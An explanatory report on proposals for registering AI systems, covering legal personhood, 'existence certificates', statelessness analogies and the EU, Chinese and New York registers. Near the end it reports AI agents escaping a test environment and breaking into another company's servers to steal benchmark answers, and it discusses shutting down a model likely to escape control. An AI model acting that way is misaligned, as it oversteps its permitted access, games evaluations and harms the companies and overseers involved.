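# UN-coordinated registration of AI systems: registration gaps, statelessness and the case for common rules

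## What the proposal is and the terms it uses

UN-coordinated registration of AI systems is a proposal for the United Nations to guide states towards common rules for how they register advanced AI systems. Some legal scholars expect governments to enter such systems in official records, possibly as persons with rights of their own. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), two lawyers and a philosopher, give the only explicit version of the proposal in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* They write that the best way to give future AI systems identity documents would be through a "United Nations guided process". The paper first appeared in November 2025, and the Case Western Reserve Journal of Law, Technology & the Internet published it in 2026.

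The paper gives three reasons for a UN process but doesn't explain any of them. The process would harmonise registration, which presumably means that the same kind of system would qualify in Canada and in Japan and that its papers would have the same force in both. It would also prevent registration gaps, in which a system that ought to be on some state's register is on none. Finally, it would manage disputes over jurisdiction, which the paper treats as inevitable. One such dispute would follow from double registration, where two states register the same system under conflicting rules. Elsewhere, the paper borrows another example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked which authority has jurisdiction over a robot whose body is in one town while a server in another does its thinking.

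The proposal rests on a guess by Alexander and colleagues that individual states will set their own policies if nobody coordinates them. No world court rules on who gets a legal identity or how states keep their civil registers. The nearest candidate, the UN's International Court of Justice, hears only disputes between states, so neither an AI system nor its developer could ask it to order a registration. A case between two governments would normally come after at least one of them had acted. Most states also have identity systems they could adapt, so a government could act first without waiting for others. Of the 198 states in a World Bank dataset that the paper cites, 175 have a national identity system, and 161 of those systems exist in digital form.

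An earlier form of the idea appears in *The United Nations and Robot Rights* (Alexander, 2023), a short comment that Heather Alexander, the paper's first author, published two years before the paper. The paper cites it in a footnote to the sentence about the UN. In the comment, Alexander predicted that robots would probably gain legal rights within fifty years, possibly in several countries, and that these might include civil rights such as voting. She asked the UN to convene a working group on robot rights to guide member states through the change.

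Her forecast is about politics and does not depend on machines becoming conscious. She observed that companies already sell companion robots for people to form relationships with, and predicted that many owners will come to believe their robots are conscious moral agents even if experts disagree. She mentioned that Google put an engineer on leave after he claimed that its chatbot LaMDA was as sentient as a human child. She expected many people to conclude that robots deserve rights, and some legislatures to follow them, because science may never settle whether robots are conscious and because robots, unlike animals, can talk and take part in society and government. Early evidence from the United States points the other way. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, count four states that have passed laws against AI personhood. These laws are weak evidence about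 what some 200 countries will do over the next fifty years, but they do suggest that countries will disagree, and the case for coordination depends on that part of the forecast.

Alexander began her career at the UN's refugee agency. The PRISM podcast episode *Heather Alexander* describes how her work on statelessness and legal identity led her to the legal status of machines. This background probably explains why the 2025 proposal draws on birth certificates and passports, where another lawyer might have started from product safety or company law.

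### How much the proposal leaves open

The passage on registration by states and the UN takes up two sentences of a long paper on another subject. The paper compares three legal classifications for AI systems (object, corporate-style person, and person in the full sense that humans are) to determine which would best preserve the coherence of the law as these systems become more like people. It tentatively concludes that full personhood would do so for some future systems. The remark about the UN appears in a list of that option's advantages, and the paper does not return to it. The conclusion recommends two immediate steps: expert panels to agree on criteria for personhood, and methods for balancing the rights of AI persons against other interests such as public safety. Neither recommendation mentions registration or the UN.

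The proposal leaves most of its details to whoever carries it out, including which systems would qualify. The authors admit that they "have failed to clearly define" the term "future AI systems", and say this is no accident, since the term is hard to define. They leave the criteria to legislatures and courts, and take some comfort from the 1951 Refugee Convention, whose drafters disagreed deeply about who counts as a refugee but agreed on a definition that states use today.

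Because AI systems are not born, a court or government office would issue an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate, modelled on the passport or the certificate of nationality. The proposal does not specify whether the system would be entered in the ordinary civil register, beside births and deaths, or in a new one. It also does not specify which state should act. The country where the developer has its headquarters, the country where the servers are and the country where most of the users live all have some claim, and for a large commercial system these could easily be three or more different countries. The proposal names no UN body to run the process, and "guided" could cover anything from a model form to a binding treaty.

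None of this refutes the proposal, but it means the paper offers a direction and some reasons for it without yet providing a design.

### Persons and objects

Most legal systems classify everything as either a legal person or an object. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. A dog is an object, so if it bites the postman, his claim is against the owner. Laws that protect dogs from cruelty also place duties on people. English-speaking lawyers sometimes use "legal person" only for companies, but this report uses the term in the wider sense, which includes every human being.

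Persons come in two kinds. A fictional person is one that law creates, such as a company. "Fictional" here means made, as a contract is, rather than unreal. A non-fictional person is a being that the law recognises as a person because of what it is, and so far only humans have qualified. Take a baker who runs her shop through a company. A court can dissolve the company but not the baker, because the company is a legal device and the law can withdraw what it gave. For the same reason, a court can change the company's rights or look past it to make her pay its debts. Alexander and colleagues hold that nothing can be both kinds of person or be upgraded from one kind to the other.

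The contents of a register would depend on whether a state created a fictional person connected with an AI system or recognised the system itself as a non-fictional person. In the first case, the fictional person might be a company whose officers had to look after the system. The register would list the company, and the system would remain an object. The authors interpret New Zealand's 2017 law on the Whanganui River this way. In their view, the legal person is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, and the water is still not a person. In the second case, the register would list the system itself. The identity documents the authors describe make sense only in this case. Their argument for it rests partly on the claim that "natural", in the legal term "natural person", contrasts with "created by law" and does not rule out something manufactured.

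The law currently treats AI systems as objects. Alexander and colleagues found this in liability law, copyright and AI safety regulation, wherever the law had taken a position. When a self-driving car crashes, courts divide blame among the driver, the manufacturer and others in the supply chain, but assign none to the car. The US Copyright Office will not accept a machine as an author. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but Alexander and colleagues find it unclear what legal effect this had. Lawyers still disagree about what kind of object an AI system is (a product, a service or an online platform), and the answer matters a good deal for who pays when something goes wrong, but none of these classifications would make the system a legal person.

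Alexander, Simon and Pinard accept this for the systems of their own day. They think calling a chatbot a person would cause more confusion than it removed, partly because developers copy, retrain and merge these systems, and nobody could say which copy held the rights. The journal version, *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2026), keeps this judgement, but says only that object status is adequate for systems existing "as of 2025". In September 2026, Alexander and the social scientist Lucius Caviola wrote that legal personhood for today's large language models, the technology behind chatbots, is "probably not warranted". They were less sure about advanced AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human direction, and called for study of when a legal status might suit them. It is therefore unclear whether the proposal applies to any system now running.

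### Registration, legal identity and nationality

Registration is the entry of a person, thing or system in an official record. Its effects depend on the register. Police use a car's registration to find out who should receive a speeding ticket, but the car itself gets no rights or benefits from being registered. Birth registration helps a child get a passport and a school place and, later, vote.

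Legal identity is official recognition that someone exists as a non-fictional person, and it normally comes from birth registration. When a mother shows her son's birth certificate to enrol him at school, she is proving his legal identity. The United Nations' operational definition for its agencies describes legal identity as "the basic characteristics of an individual's identity", such as name, sex, and place and date of birth, which a civil registration authority confers by recording the birth and issuing a certificate. If nobody registered the birth, another legally recognised identification authority may confer legal identity. Legal identity is retired when a death certificate is issued. According to a 2020 United Nations paper, a UN expert group developed this wording with the World Bank as part of an effort to give the UN a single position on identity from birth to death.

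An AI system fits this definition badly. It has no sex or date of birth, and it is hard to say what would count as its death. Alexander and colleagues respond by reducing the definition to its core, recognition as a non-fictional person, and by pointing out that documents other than a birth certificate can establish that recognition. The UN text supports the second point, because it allows for people whose births were not recorded. But the drafters wrote that exception for human beings, and reading "individual" to include software would take a new political decision. The proposal can use the existing definition as a model, but the definition does not authorize any state to start registering AI systems.

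For refugees, the definition leaves the main responsibility for proof of identity with states but also lets an internationally recognised and mandated authority issue it. The UN's scheme therefore already allows an international body to issue identity papers when the ordinary link between a person and a government has broken down. Alexander and colleagues do not build on this, although it is closer to what they want than the birth certificate is.

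Registration also needs to be kept separate from rights. International law gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law, and an unregistered baby has that right as much as any other. *The Citizen Lab's Submission to the UN on Universal Birth Registration* (Arroyo, Carter and colleagues, 2025), from a University of Toronto group that studies digital technology and human rights, criticises international organisations for describing birth registration as a "prerequisite for other rights", because the description helps governments to exclude people by refusing them papers. The warning applies more strongly to AI systems. Officials who meet an unregistered child can see that she is a human being, but they could not identify an unregistered AI system as a person so easily, and in practice the register entry might be the only thing that did so. Whoever controlled the register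 would then control the status, which is an uncomfortable result for authors who hold that the law recognises non-fictional persons and does not create them.

Nationality is the legal bond between a person and a state. It is separate from legal identity, though people often acquire both at the same time. A baby born in Paris to Canadian tourists gets a French birth record and her parents' nationality. Ships and aircraft also get a nationality, through registration, which is why a cargo ship may fly the flag of a country it never visits.

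A person is stateless if no state considers them a national under its law. This can happen to a child born in a country that grants nationality only by descent, if the parents' own country does not let them pass on theirs. The UN estimates that more than ten million people are stateless. A ship is stateless if it has no valid registration with any state. In discussions of AI, the word is an analogy that compares a system either to a stateless person or to a stateless ship.

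A separate literature on AI and statelessness examines how governments' use of AI affects stateless people. Tucker (2025), in *We Need to Start Talking About Artificial Intelligence and Statelessness*, discusses a British plan to estimate migrants' ages by facial recognition, under which a stateless child could lose the protections meant for children if the software classified her as an adult. That problem exists now, but it has no bearing on whether anyone should register the software.

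### Two purposes a register can serve

A state might register an AI system to recognise it as a person, which is the purpose Alexander and her co-authors have in mind. It might also register the system only to keep track of it, as it does with objects such as cars and medicines, so that inspectors know what is in use and who is responsible for it. This second purpose requires no view about consciousness or rights.

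It is easy to confuse registering a product with registering a birth. Forward Future's newsletter article *Before AI Agents Need Rights, They Need Identity* starts from the practical difficulty that someone can copy, reset or replace an agent while its public name stays the same, and that its earnings may sit in a human's account. It suggests a lasting identity record for agents. It compares this to recording a child's birth, with name, parentage, date, jurisdiction and "chain of responsibility", and adds that greater autonomy comes later. Most of those details would be just as useful in a product register, but the comparison with a child adds an expectation that the agent will grow up.

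Some researchers would deny that the line is sharp. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in a paper from Google DeepMind, treat personhood as a bundle of obligations, which a society can confer on an AI agent where it needs someone to hold accountable, and reject the search for a single essential definition. On that view, a register could attach a few duties to each agent without settling what personhood is. Alexander and colleagues think such halfway forms are incoherent. They argue that people have either set up a legal device, which they can alter as they please, or recognised a being whose claims do not depend on what suits people.

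The purpose of registration matters more to the case for common rules than its label. If a tracked product is on no register, its users and anyone it harms may not be able to find a responsible company, whereas a recognised person who is on no register bears the loss themselves. The difference is even greater when an entry is removed, since a state can take a scrapped car off its register without objection. According to Alexander and colleagues, stripping a human being of legal identity is a graver violation than taking away citizenship, and international law allows it only where the person keeps some form of legal identity elsewhere.

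## Registering an AI system as a legal person

If a state recognised some AI systems as non-fictional persons, it would have to register them much as it registers births. A parent or hospital reports a birth, and a registrar records it and issues a certificate. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Convention on the Rights of the Child oblige states to register births. Alexander and colleagues point out that international law requires no other kind of civil registration. A birth certificate can stop a family from marrying off a girl of fourteen, and decades later it can help her prove that she is her father's heir.

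Recognition as a non-fictional person brings basic rights, such as life, due process and freedom from slavery, but voting and holding office also depend on nationality. An "existence certificate" for an AI system would cover only the basic rights. A system that held one could ask a court to rule that nobody may own it, but it could not vote unless a state also made it a citizen.

### How an existence certificate would work

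A legislature would define which kinds of system qualify. A court or agency would then decide whether a particular system met the criteria and issue a certificate, perhaps a digital one. Because the rule would be general, lawyers would not need to draft a founding document for each system, whereas they do for each new company. Alexander and colleagues consider this an advantage over company-style personhood, and they think states could adapt machinery they already have. They cite the passport, which states turned into an international system around the First World War, and the World Bank's count of national identity systems.

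Birth registration and passport systems are good evidence that most states have the offices and databases to register AI systems as legal persons, but weaker evidence that they could run such a scheme. Most of the work would be deciding whether an AI system is a person. No identity office has ever had to make that decision, because nobody has to decide whether a newborn child is a person, and passports spread among states that already agreed about who was human.

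Someone, such as a developer, a user or a charity, would also have to apply on the system's behalf, because an object cannot petition a court. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes how the Nonhuman Rights Project went to court to free two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko. The courts accepted that the animals were intelligent but refused to call them persons, reasoning that rights presuppose duties. Critics replied that babies have no duties either. An AI system would face a further obstacle, because the company best placed to apply for it would lose valuable property if the application succeeded. A register that relied on developers to apply might therefore miss the systems with the best claims.

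Governments have so far made only symbolic gestures. In 2017, Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for the robot Sophia, and Tokyo granted online "residency" to a chatbot that played a seven-year-old boy. Chesterman calls such gestures publicity stunts, and neither system appears to have gained a right it could enforce.

### The argument from coherence

Alexander and colleagues base their case on legal coherence, the idea that laws should make sense together and not contradict one another, rather than on machine suffering. They predict that people will come to treat human-like machines as spouses, colleagues and heirs, and that laws classing those machines as objects will produce contradictions. They think that company-style personhood would not remove these contradictions, and that legal identity may therefore be the best choice for some future systems.

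Lawyers may need less coherence than the argument supposes, though few would oppose coherence itself. Chesterman quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who observed a century ago that courts and legislatures manage without an agreed theory of legal personality, and that seeking one had sometimes made particular disputes harder to settle. Alexander and colleagues can answer with cases in which confusion about personhood did harm. Canadian women won the federal vote in 1918 but could not sit in the Senate until a court ruled in 1929 that they were "persons" under the constitution.

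That answer gives a legislature a reason to pick a consistent rule, but not a reason to pick any particular one. The rule that no machine is ever a person is consistent, and a few American states have enacted something close to it. The argument therefore depends on the prediction that such a rule will fail.

The main example is marriage, which requires consent that an object cannot legally give. A country could pass a special law allowing people to marry companion robots while still treating the robots as objects, but the couples would soon face problems. If a woman and her robot husband adopted a daughter, the robot could not sign the girl up for a school activity or take her on a trip alone, because an object has no parental rights. A neighbouring country might also refuse to recognise the marriage.

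The simplest remedy is to forbid marriages between people and robots. Alexander and colleagues doubt that a ban would last if many people wanted such marriages, since courts and human rights treaties treat the choice of a spouse as fundamental. But that right belongs to two people who choose each other. It gives a man no claim to marry his car, however many other men want the same thing, and it would give him no claim to marry a robot unless the robot could choose as well. Alexander and colleagues partly grant this, because their prediction also supposes that robots will show a capacity for love and an understanding of what marriage involves.

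People could probably leave a robot an inheritance or have it do business on their behalf without making it a legal person, though some writers find such workarounds hard to imagine. Many American states let owners leave money in trust for a pet's care. Chesterman notes that electronic agents already conclude contracts for people under laws that treat a program's mistake as its user's.

The comparison with slavery is more serious. Roman slaves were property, yet they ran businesses for their owners, and under early Roman law nobody could sue them. In the United States, politicians had to decide whether people who were legally property counted towards their state's share of representatives. When Dred Scott, an enslaved man who had lived in free states, sued for his freedom, the Supreme Court held that even freed slaves were not citizens, although many had been voting for years. Alexander and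 colleagues fear that a workforce of human-like machines would bring back such contradictions.

Slave law was contradictory because the property it governed was plainly human. A tractor does the work of several farmhands without creating that contradiction. Whether an AI worker is more like the slave or the tractor depends on what the AI is, which is the question the argument was meant to set aside. *Robot Rights?* (Birhane and van Dijk, 2020) argues that anyone who talks of enslaving a robot has already implicitly humanised it.

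The authors could reply that law has to deal with what people believe, and that a widespread belief in robot persons would cause the contradictions even if it were false. But this reply conflicts with their own account, in which the law recognises a non-fictional person because of what that being is, and a declaration cannot make something a person in its own right. A legislature that issued existence certificates because voters had become attached to their robots would be creating a status for its own convenience, which is how the authors describe fictional personhood. Coherence can therefore support a certificate only for a system that already qualifies on other grounds, which leaves open the moral question of whether any system does.

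### Why the authors reject a company for each system

Setting up a company for each AI system would avoid much of this trouble, and Alexander and colleagues acknowledge the advantages. Lawmakers could choose the company's rights and duties, and nobody would have to define an AI system before drafting the legal documents. The company could also hold money. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish have tried offering Claude, Anthropic's AI model, donations to a charity of its choice in return for cooperation, and an account in its own name would make such promises easier to keep.

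The first difficulty is called the non-identity problem. The company would be a legal person, but the AI system would remain separate from it. If the maker of a care robot named Ada set up Ada Ltd, the company could sue and own property, while the robot would still be an object in law. A baker can run her own company, but Ada could not run Ada Ltd, because an object has no legal power to direct anything. Lawmakers might require the directors to follow Ada's wishes, but they would then have to explain how something that cannot legally speak can express a wish.

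The derogability problem is that all of a company's rights are derogable, meaning the law can limit or withdraw them. A court could dissolve Ada Ltd if its owners had set it up to evade tax, and parliament could rewrite its powers. A company could not give Ada a protection as strong as the human right to freedom from slavery, which holds even in wartime and which nobody can sign away.

The wrong-rights problem is that some rights, such as liberty and voting, do not suit companies, however secure those rights might be. If companies could vote, a woman who controlled ten of them would have eleven votes. The proposed solution, existence certificates, has a similar problem. If every copy of an AI system could obtain a certificate and then citizenship, a developer with influence over its copies could control far more votes.

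A company might still be a good way to manage risk, even if these problems make it a poor way to bring a robot into a family. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes that AI systems act through operating companies with a fixed purpose, each inside a holding company that humans control. The scheme takes no position on consciousness, and a pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development. Brensing favours this status partly because humans could withdraw it if the arrangement went wrong. Alexander and colleagues could accept all of this and still say that it gives nothing to the AI system itself. The scheme would need no new kind of register, because the companies could go on the ordinary company register.

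The European Parliament once considered a status between the two. A draft motion, reported by Fortune (2016), suggested making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" and proposed a register linking each smart robot to a fund that would cover its legal liabilities. The Parliament's 2017 resolution asked the European Commission to consider the new status. Alexander and colleagues think the idea is confused, because the robot itself would hold the rights, as a human does, but lawmakers would choose those rights to suit themselves, as they do for companies.

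### Objections to recognising any machine

The resolution provoked an open letter by Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, asking the Commission not to create electronic persons (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). The letter called the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic", and more than 150 experts had signed it by April 2018 (Euronews, 2018). Alexander and colleagues give a later total of 285 and cite the letter as evidence that company-style personhood is unpopular and that in-between forms are muddled. But the letter also rejects their preferred option. In the passage Gizmodo quotes, the signatories say that a robot's status cannot follow the natural-person model because the robot "would then hold human rights", including dignity and integrity.

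Alexander and colleagues see holding such rights as the purpose of the status, so that sentence alone will not persuade them. The letter's stronger argument is that it is counter-intuitive to treat machines as persons when they lack free will, self-awareness and moral agency. That fairly describes the robots of 2018, but it does not settle how to treat a machine that had those qualities.

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights, and that better engineering would not change this. They also call robot rights a smoke screen and warn that talk of sentient machines could shield today's AI companies from responsibility for surveillance and environmental damage. In their view, the closest legal precedent is corporate rights, which they say have increased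 the power of capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters.

The smoke-screen charge is about the effects of the debate, and it could be right even if some future machine deserved rights. Alexander and colleagues have a partial defence, since they reject the corporate model and want today's systems to remain objects. They have less to say against the claim about what kind of thing a machine is. They hold that "natural" persons need not be biological, and that most people would accept as a person any being that was both sentient and capable of moral reasoning. Birhane and colleagues would deny that a machine could ever be either.

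Chesterman is more cautious. He considers both practical grounds for personhood, such as making sure that someone pays for damage, and moral ones, and finds neither sufficient yet. He argues that ordinary liability law can handle the practical cases, and he sees no evidence that any AI system is conscious. He concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. Alexander and colleagues take a similar view of present systems. Chesterman also lists an international charter among the options for the future, to stop any one jurisdiction from granting or denying recognition in a way that upsets legal uniformity. One can therefore oppose AI personhood and still want states to coordinate their decisions about it.

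In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) also treat consciousness as central. They do not rule out conscious machines, but argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They add that even if today's leading systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the swarm-like way these systems work makes the problem worse. Such systems would be awkward to register, because a registrar has to enter one person on each line.

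The computer scientist Joanna Bryson suggests avoiding the dispute by not building robots that raise the question. Alexander and colleagues agree that this would be the surest way to keep the law clear, but they argue that commercial, military and scientific ambitions have too much momentum for anyone to stop. That forecast could be wrong. Chesterman gives human cloning and biological weapons as examples of red lines, although he doubts that prohibition often stops a technology from spreading. Bryson's approach would also require even more international agreement than a register, because nearly every country would have to follow it.

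### Liability and recalls

Many critics fear that AI persons would shield their makers from liability. If a self-driving car were a person, Chesterman writes, the manufacturer could argue that the car should pay, but the car might own nothing. Alexander and colleagues answer that making an AI system a person does not free everyone else from liability. Employers often pay for harm their employees cause, and parents sometimes pay for harm their children cause. A legislature could also require insurance.

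Research by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank suggests that insurance is a weaker answer than it looks. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), owners can create AI entities at almost no cost, so they could split their business among many that each hold very little money. A minimum capital requirement for each entity would then achieve little. Many entities would also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once, whereas insurance works best when only a few customers claim at a time. Zucca is writing about limited liability, a feature of companies, but cheap copying and shared defects would be just as troublesome with existence certificates. The comparison with employees is also incomplete, because a system that nobody may own might have no employer, and its victims would then have to sue a defendant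 without money.

Safety recalls raise a harder conflict. A carmaker that finds faulty brakes can recall every car and scrap the worst. An AI developer might discover that one of its models was dangerously likely to escape human control. If that model were a non-fictional person with a right to go on existing, destroying every copy could amount to killing it. Alexander and colleagues answer that pausing an AI system, unlike stopping a human heart, need not cause harm. They add that a system confident of its rights would have more reason to comply with a recall. Nobody has tested that second claim on a system that has legal rights.

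Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, develop the first answer under American law. They conclude that the government could require an off-switch even for AI systems with fundamental rights, provided the shutdown was reversible. Someone would have to store the system's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and its current state, and safety reviews would be periodic or continuous. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. This seems a workable compromise for most cases, although it assumes that the stored copy is safe from theft and that the switch works.

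Under the compromise, a register would need a category that human records lack, for a person who is neither active nor dead. The state would have to keep the entry open and make sure that someone preserved the system's files, perhaps long after the developer had gone bankrupt. In a footnote, Alexander and colleagues say that limiting the fundamental rights of AI systems would most likely take a treaty signed by a majority of UN members. If so, states would need to agree on rules for switching systems off before they issued many certificates, since a system lawfully suspended in one country might have a legal claim in another against whoever suspended it.

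### How governments misuse civil registers

Registration has often hurt the people it records. Before the modern human rights system, governments used identity records to strip minorities of their nationality and seize their land, as Nazi Germany did to Jews. Governments still use civil registers to deny people rights, and some register residents as stateless who might otherwise claim citizenship. Alexander and colleagues call civil registration a double-edged sword, but they argue that such uses are almost always illegal and that states break human rights law in many other areas too. That is true, but it is little comfort to someone registered as stateless.

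AI systems would be easier to exclude from a register than people. A person wrongly left off can appeal to treaties that plainly cover her, but a system refused a certificate would first have to show that any of them applied to it. A government could also satisfy public opinion by issuing existence certificates and then refuse citizenship to every holder, creating a class of registered persons with no nationality. A later government that wanted to shut these systems down could use the register to find them. Any state that gave papers to software while withholding them from people born on its territory would have to justify the difference.

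### If no AI system qualifies

This matters only if some AI system qualifies as a non-fictional person. If the critics are right that none does, a register of AI persons would have no entries, and being left off it would not harm a machine as lacking a birth certificate harms a child. The comparison with human legal identity would then give the UN no reason to act.

Governments would still have reasons to know which systems are in use and who is responsible for them. Chesterman wants traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security against harm. Hoel and Aguirre, who think AI personhood would be disastrous, also recommend registration. Such a register would list AI systems as objects, as a vehicle register lists cars. Its value would depend on whether an inspector or an injured person could use it to find someone who could be held accountable.

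## Registering AI models and agents without making them persons

The European Union, China and New York already require companies to register certain AI systems or to register themselves as their developers, but none of them treats the systems as legal persons. Registration is meant to provide what Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls legibility. A government has to know that something exists, and who is behind it, before it can regulate it. Existing AI registers differ considerably in what they cover, and several lawyers have proposed registers that would go further.

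### The European Union's database

The EU's AI Act requires a company to register itself and any high-risk AI system in an EU database before selling the system in the European Union. The requirement covers uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Because registration depends on a system's use, regardless of its size, a small program that ranks applicants for a warehouse job must be registered, while a far more powerful chatbot that people use to write poems does not have to be.

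An entry gives the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, and the countries where it is on sale. Anyone can read it. Public authorities must also register their own use of a high-risk system, so a tenant could find out that the city housing office uses software to score applications, and who made the software. A private bank that scores loan applications does not have to register its use.

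The database is less useful to some of the people with the most at stake. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current text, under which entries for police, migration, asylum and border systems contain less information and go in a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. An asylum seeker could not look up who made the software that assessed her claim. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, go on national registers instead. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes.

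A provider must register a system whose use is on the list even if it concludes that the system is not high-risk, for instance because the system only prepares material for a person to review. The European Commission proposed dropping this requirement in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The EU's two data protection bodies objected that the change would undermine accountability and public trust, as the law firm Taylor Wessing reports, and the requirement survived in the final amendments, which came into force on 27 July 2026. This was a sensible outcome, because a provider has an interest in judging its own system harmless, and without an entry an inspector might never learn that the provider had made that judgement.

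The same amendments delayed the rules for Annex III systems by sixteen months. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws apply from 2 August 2028. The database will probably contain little until the rules apply. A large provider that then fails to register a high-risk system will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

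A separate duty covers general-purpose models, which developers can build into many different products. The Act presumes that such a model could cause large-scale harm if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model as carrying this risk without being notified, and it must publish a list of all such models.

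Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it to keep the technical documents for ten years and answer the authorities' questions. A representative who thinks the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the Commission why. This named representative may be more useful than the list to an official trying to reach a company on another continent.

### China and New York

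China's registers are older. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. Rules from August 2023 extended this duty to generative AI services with the same potential, which must also undergo a security assessment. The filing names the company, describes the type of algorithm and its use, and includes a self-assessment. The regulator publishes lists of successful filings, and had counted 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. It can impose only small fines, but it can also suspend a service.

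Filing an AI model in China can be more like applying for a licence than adding a record, because a company may first have to satisfy officials about what its chatbot says. Hadfield mentions a 2024 draft security standard that requires a model to answer a set share of questions from a standard list "correctly". In Europe, a provider registers a system to report that it exists. If the United Nations tried to harmonise registration, it would have to decide which of these two kinds it meant.

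In early 2026, Hadfield wrote that the United States had no register specifically for AI. New York opened one on 10 November. The state's RAISE Act requires large developers of frontier (the most advanced) models to register by 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer counts as large if its model took more than 10^26 operations to train and the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Smaller developers of frontier models must publish information about their models and report serious incidents, but do not have to register.

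A developer must file a disclosure statement identifying its business before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours. The state's public records law does not cover these reports, so an injured person might be unable to read the one about her own case.

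AI Law Wiki puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day. A company that ignored the duty for a year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. Other violations can cost $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offenders. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced the unit on 17 November. With that unit in place, the daily fine may not matter much, because large companies seldom ignore a regulator openly, but it would be a weak incentive for a company that had a reason to hide.

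Other states have their own frontier AI laws. California's took effect in January 2026 and one in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A developer could therefore face several sets of rules within the United States.

### Proposals for national registries of models

Three years before New York opened its portal, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) called on governments to register every generative model at least slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They would keep the model and data files, and only the government would see the disclosures. In the United States, an office in an existing department such as Commerce or Energy could run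 the registry.

The threshold marked the point beyond which governments knew too little about models, and did not imply that models became dangerous there. Hadfield and her co-authors expected it to move. A threshold set just above GPT-4 in 2023 would now cover a great many models, and if it were never raised, the registry would fill with systems that officials already understood.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2024) turned the idea into a design. A developer would register a model before deploying it and check the entry twice a year. The entry would also include the computing power used in training, the hardware, the model's security measures, the results of safety tests and how the developer monitors the model after release. Developers could group related models into families and keep full information only for the most capable. Registration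 would not require passing a test or obtaining a licence.

Both proposals rely mainly on customers for enforcement. The 2023 version would make it unlawful for any company, private individual or government office to use an unregistered model. McKernon and colleagues would also fine developers a percentage of their annual turnover, but only as a second line of enforcement. Hadfield would limit the customer's duty to commercial buyers. She compares it to an employer's duty to check that a new recruit may work in the country, or a bank's duty to check that a company exists before opening an account for it. A hospital that wanted an AI system to summarise patients' notes would first have to check that the model was registered.

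This arrangement has three advantages. The government would not have to search for unregistered models, because developers would lose sales if they stayed off the register. The arrangement would also reach foreign developers with no office in the country, since their local customers would face the penalty. Finally, it would give officials what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". If they discovered a serious danger, they could suspend a model's registration, and every customer would have to stop using it.

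It would also be difficult to run. For the off-switch to work quickly, a customer's software might have to check the register every time it sent the model a request. A business that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers has no seller who could cut off its supply, and Hadfield leaves open whether such a business should have to check at all. Suspending a model would be drastic once thousands of hospitals, banks and shops depended on it. If only one country ordered the suspension, the model would still be available in others.

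Hadfield and colleagues accept that most of those who register will mean no harm. They argue that a duty to register would still help the police, because anyone who tried to evade such a simple rule would attract attention. This would work for a company with customers, but a criminal group using a stolen model for its own purposes would not have to show anyone a registration.

### Registers for AI agents

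A register of models helps a government learn which models exist, but someone who has lost money to an AI agent needs to know whom to sue. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Pearson points out in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that Hugging Face could easily have identified a defendant. A furniture maker would find this harder if an anonymous customer's agent ordered 5,000 chairs and nobody paid.

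Companies register an address where a court can send legal papers. Hadfield argues that agents acting independently in markets will need a similar registration. She would make this register public, but keep her register of models confidential. Legislatures could require each agent's entry to name a responsible person or company. She thinks the law may eventually let agents sue and be sued in their own names, which would make them fictional persons, but a register could work without that step.

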